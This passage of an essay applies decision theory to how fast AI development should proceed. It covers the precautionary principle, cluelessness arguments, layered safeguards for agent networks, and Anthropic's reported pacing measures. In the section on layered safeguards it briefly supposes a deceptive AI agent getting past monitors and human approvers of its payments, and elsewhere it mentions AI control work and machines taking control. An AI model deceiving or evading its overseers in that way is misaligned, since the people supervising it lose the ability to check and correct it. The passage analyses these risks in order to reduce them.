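Now suppose the government assigns a probability of 85 percent to ordinary growth, 10 percent to a runaway and 5 percent to something it has not thought of. The two listed outcomes contribute 3.5 points to the expected value of full speed, 5.8 to caution and −0.5 to stopping. To finish the calculation, the government needs to know how well each option would do in an outcome it cannot describe. The table shows two possibilities.

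| What the unlisted outcome turns out to be | Full speed | Cautious progress | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease that only much better AI could cure in time | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| A danger that any further progress sets off | −200 | −200 | 0 |

With the disease, the expected values become 3.5, 0.8 and −5.5, so full speed is best. It also has the smallest maximum regret and the least bad worst outcome. With the danger that progress sets off, stopping is best by all three rules. Someone who preferred caution could make it best by all three by imagining an outcome that subtracts 60 points at full speed, 100 after stopping and nothing under caution.

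Expected value offers some protection against this, because an unlikely outcome has to make a large difference to change the ranking. If the unlisted outcome has a 5 percent credence, it must favour full speed over caution by more than 46 points to reverse their order. If its credence falls to 1 percent and the other 4 points go to ordinary growth, the difference must be more than about 220. Minimax regret and maximin offer no such protection because they ignore probabilities. A government using either rule would have to respond to any outcome it could imagine, however far-fetched.

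A missing option can also change the answer. Suppose someone proposes a reckless programme that would score 60 if growth stayed ordinary and −200 if it ran away. The government would never choose it under minimax regret, but its 60 points raise the regret for every other option. The largest regrets in the original table become 50 for full speed, 52 for caution and 60 for stopping, so minimax regret now favours full speed over caution.

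### The precautionary principle

Many people respond to unknown dangers with the precautionary principle. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A stronger version forbids anything new until whoever wants to do it shows that it is safe.

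The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. A regulator who delays a drug to avoid side effects lets some patients die of the disease. Similarly, a government that stops AI development might leave people without a cure they turn out to need. Full speed, caution and stopping could each lead to disaster, so a government that applied the principle consistently could not choose any of them. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the risks.

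Defenders of the precautionary principle have narrowed it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel added a consistency test: a precaution must not be ruled out by the same version of the principle that justifies it.

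These limits answer Sunstein's objection for harms that people can describe. Gardiner's second condition is doubtful for AI, though, because people who are already ill care a great deal about the better medicine it could bring. People also can't apply Steel's test to harms they haven't thought of, because a precaution may have unforeseen harms too.

A better argument for caution is that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A government that slows down can usually speed up again, but it may not be able to reverse a runaway. Delay also causes permanent harm, such as deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. The argument's strength depends on how much a government would learn while it waited.

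### Plans that hold up in many models

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND, describes another approach, called robust decision making. Analysts look for a plan that does tolerably under many different models instead of the best plan under one. They use a computer to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again.

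RAND researchers later did this for a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found the conditions in which its long-term plan would do badly, such as a much drier climate, and looked for measures that would help if those conditions arose. The agency could see where its plan was weak without first agreeing on the probability of a drier climate.

Applied to the invented scores, the method would compare the options under models that disagree about the chance of a runaway.

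| Chance of a runaway | Full speed | Cautious progress | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 7.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 4.4 | −1.0 |
| 50% | −20.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| 80% | −38.0 | −6.4 | −4.0 |

Caution is never more than 2.4 points behind the best option. Full speed falls 34 points behind in the last row, and stopping falls more than 9 points behind in the first. A government that could not choose between the models would have a good reason to slow down.

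All four models share the same two outcomes, however, so testing a plan against them doesn't show how it would handle an outcome they all leave out. Analysts can add more models, for instance by writing scenarios, but they still test the plan only against what somebody has imagined. The method is more useful for unknown routes when the plan includes signs to watch for and changes to make if they appear. For example, a plan to slow down whenever progress doubles for no known reason could be followed even if nobody had described the cause.

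### Preparing for damage instead of causes

In the summer of 1816, crops failed across much of Europe and New England after months of cold and rain. The main cause was the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia the year before, but the people going hungry didn't know that. Stored grain would have helped them anyway. Today, a large eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and the same food reserves would help after any of them.

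Resilience means preparing for kinds of damage rather than particular causes. There are far fewer kinds of damage than causes. A power grid might fail because of a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of, but a hospital needs a backup generator in every case.

Resilience can be worthwhile even when the listed risks alone would not justify it. Suppose the government has chosen caution and can give up one point to prepare, which would halve any loss it suffers. The listed runaway has a 10 percent chance of causing a 10-point loss, so halving that loss saves 0.5 points on average, less than the one point given up. If there is also a 5 percent chance of an unlisted disaster causing a 100-point loss, halving that loss saves another 2.5 points on average. The government should then prepare, although it still cannot describe the disaster.

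The calculation assumes that the preparations would work against the unlisted disaster. Generators and grain are of little use if nobody survives, and a hostile AI system could attack the generators. Protection can also encourage people to take bigger risks, as levees did. Resilience is therefore better suited to disasters that leave people time to recover than to a singularity in which machines permanently take control.

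### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Someone could accept all this and still believe that, overall, slowing down is likely to make the future better. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that nobody is entitled to such a judgement if it covers everyone who will ever be affected. The argument is aimed at impartial altruists, who give moral weight to all consequences however distant, and it has three premises:

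1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that she would judge its total consequences better if she could add them all up.
2. If her picture of the consequences is vague enough, she has no such reason.
3. Her picture really is that vague for any two actions, because many possible consequences have not occurred to her and she understands others only in outline.

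So she is not justified in preferring either action on those grounds. This differs from a tie, where a small extra benefit to one action would make it the better one. When two actions cannot be compared, adding a small benefit to one may not make it better than the other.

An earlier essay, DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives a formal rule. A person should use every set of probabilities that fits her evidence, not just one, and call one action better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. Suppose the government's evidence fits any chance of a runaway from 10 to 40 percent. In the original table, caution has the highest expected value throughout that range. But if an unlisted outcome has a 5 percent chance and might favour any option over another by 150 points, it can shift a comparison by 7.5 points.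 At a 10 percent chance of a runaway, caution leads full speed by only 2.3 points and stopping by 6.3, so the government can no longer call caution better than either.

DiGiovanni applies the rule to work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have hostile goals. In his example, this work could lower the chance that AI permanently disempowers people by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. Better control could raise the chance by making companies complacent or helping them build more capable systems. He says he made these numbers up, and that nobody has a reason to choose more precise ones.

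The 2025 essay also explains why people cannot assume that the considerations they have missed resemble the ones they know. People tend to think of ideas that suit their interests, and those who like taking action may notice more reasons for it. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that sympathy for AI systems might make it easier for hostile ones to take over. This gives her another reason against her campaign, but she also has to decide whether the considerations she has not yet found are likely to be less favourable to it than she thought.

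### Whether the unknowns cancel out

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out. If you have no idea whether the consequences you have missed favour full speed or caution, you might treat both as equally likely and decide on what you know. But not knowing which side outweighs the other is no reason to think that they balance exactly. Each newly discovered consideration should also change what people expect of those still undiscovered, and these changes are unlikely to balance.

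It is reasonable to assume that the unforeseen effects of two options cancel out if swapping the options would make no difference to what you know. If you know only that a coin is biased, you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. Likewise, you have no more reason to expect unforeseen harm from dropping a pencil than from holding on to it. Full speed and caution differ in ways we already know about. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and repair a surprise, while slower progress leaves people with fewer tools to deal with one, and these opposing reasons need not be equally strong.

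Even if the unknowns do cancel out, this helps only a government that decides by expected value. Suppose an unlisted outcome is equally likely to add 100 points to caution or take 100 away, and leaves the other two options at zero. The expected values do not change, but the largest regret rises to 100 for all three options, so minimax regret no longer favours caution.

### Other replies

Unawareness affects small decisions too, since nobody can list every way that crossing a road might end. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. For crossing a road, any reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer, whereas for the whole future the answer depends on how you fill them in. This distinction is fair, but it also limits the argument, because a government that mainly wants to protect its own citizens for the next thirty years does not have to weigh every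 consequence for the whole future. It can have good reasons to prepare for a singularity without any idea whether doing so will make the universe better in a million years.

Chappell replies in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. He thinks people should be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also thinks the evidence may support a precise probability even if nobody has a method for finding it. He proposes that an action's visible short-run value is a positive sign of its long-run value.

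A commenter on Chappell's post objected that survivors of a nuclear war might become more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust his judgement over that of someone who expected this. Chappell answered that every position ultimately rests on contestable judgements, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future. His example of nuclear war is persuasive, but his principle is less helpful in deciding how fast to develop AI, because both sides can point to visible benefits, such as earlier cures from moving faster or fewer accidents from moving slower.

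In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won. In his essay, Thornley accepts that people should use many sets of probabilities but argues that they can still rule out some actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action scores 10 in the first of two outcomes and −10 in the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores −1 in both. If the probabilities could be anything, DiGiovanni's rule does not rank the third action below either of the others. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of zero whatever the probabilities are, which is better than −1.

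This shows that some impartial preferences can be justified. Whether it helps with real decisions is less clear, because people would first have to identify an action that is not best under any acceptable set of probabilities. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, called for more work and withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not changed their minds significantly.

### Layers of safeguards

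Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence against patchwork AGI that does not depend on predicting exactly what a network of agents will do. It would have four layers: rules for the market in which the agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The first layer includes insulation, which means that agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check important outputs, such as payments and code, before these affected the real world. This is close to resilience, because a checkpoint can stop a harmful payment whatever led an agent to make it.

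They expect no single layer to be enough, but think the four together could be if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that something disables every layer at once, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 percent, a hundred times as high. Adding a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly lower it.

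An unknown route could easily be such a common cause. People would design all four layers for networks of trading agents, so a singularity that came through biology would bypass them all. Even within AI, an agent that could deceive people might get past both the monitors and the person approving its payments. Layers that rely on different things, such as a physical limit on computing power and a human check, are less likely to fail together.

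### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced two such steps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) from theft. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

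The other step is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Its median estimates, which Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are highly uncertain.

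| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The pretraining delay gains little time, partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even a few times that would be short compared with six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot check.

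A waiting period instead sets a minimum time for each round in which one model helps to build the next. If a round takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15 percent longer. If AI reduced training to a week, the same wait would make each round three times as long. The wait therefore slows progress most when rounds are shortest, whatever made them short. If developers waited in every round, this loop alone could not produce infinite growth by a finite date, for the reason Ord gave. However, researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, and a new model could make a large advance in a single round.

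These estimates matter for the decision table, which assumed that caution would reduce the loss from a runaway from 50 points to 10. A delay of a few days is unlikely to reduce it that much. Suppose the delay scores 9.8 if growth stays ordinary, almost the same as full speed, but −45 if growth runs away. It is still better than full speed if the chance of a runaway is above about 4 percent. But stopping now becomes better than this weaker caution at about 20 percent, rather than the 61.5 percent needed with the caution assumed in the table.

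The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, a 14-day wait for each would delay it by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

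They disagree mainly about dangers already described and about what competitors would do. The value of a delay against an unknown route to a singularity depends on how people use the time. Anthropic is using its six weeks for security and alignment, which would help against many ways of losing control of its own models, including some that nobody has thought of. A 14-day wait would give its staff time to examine a new model for unexpected abilities before using it to help build another. Neither measure would slow a singularity that came from a network of other companies' agents or from a field outside AI.
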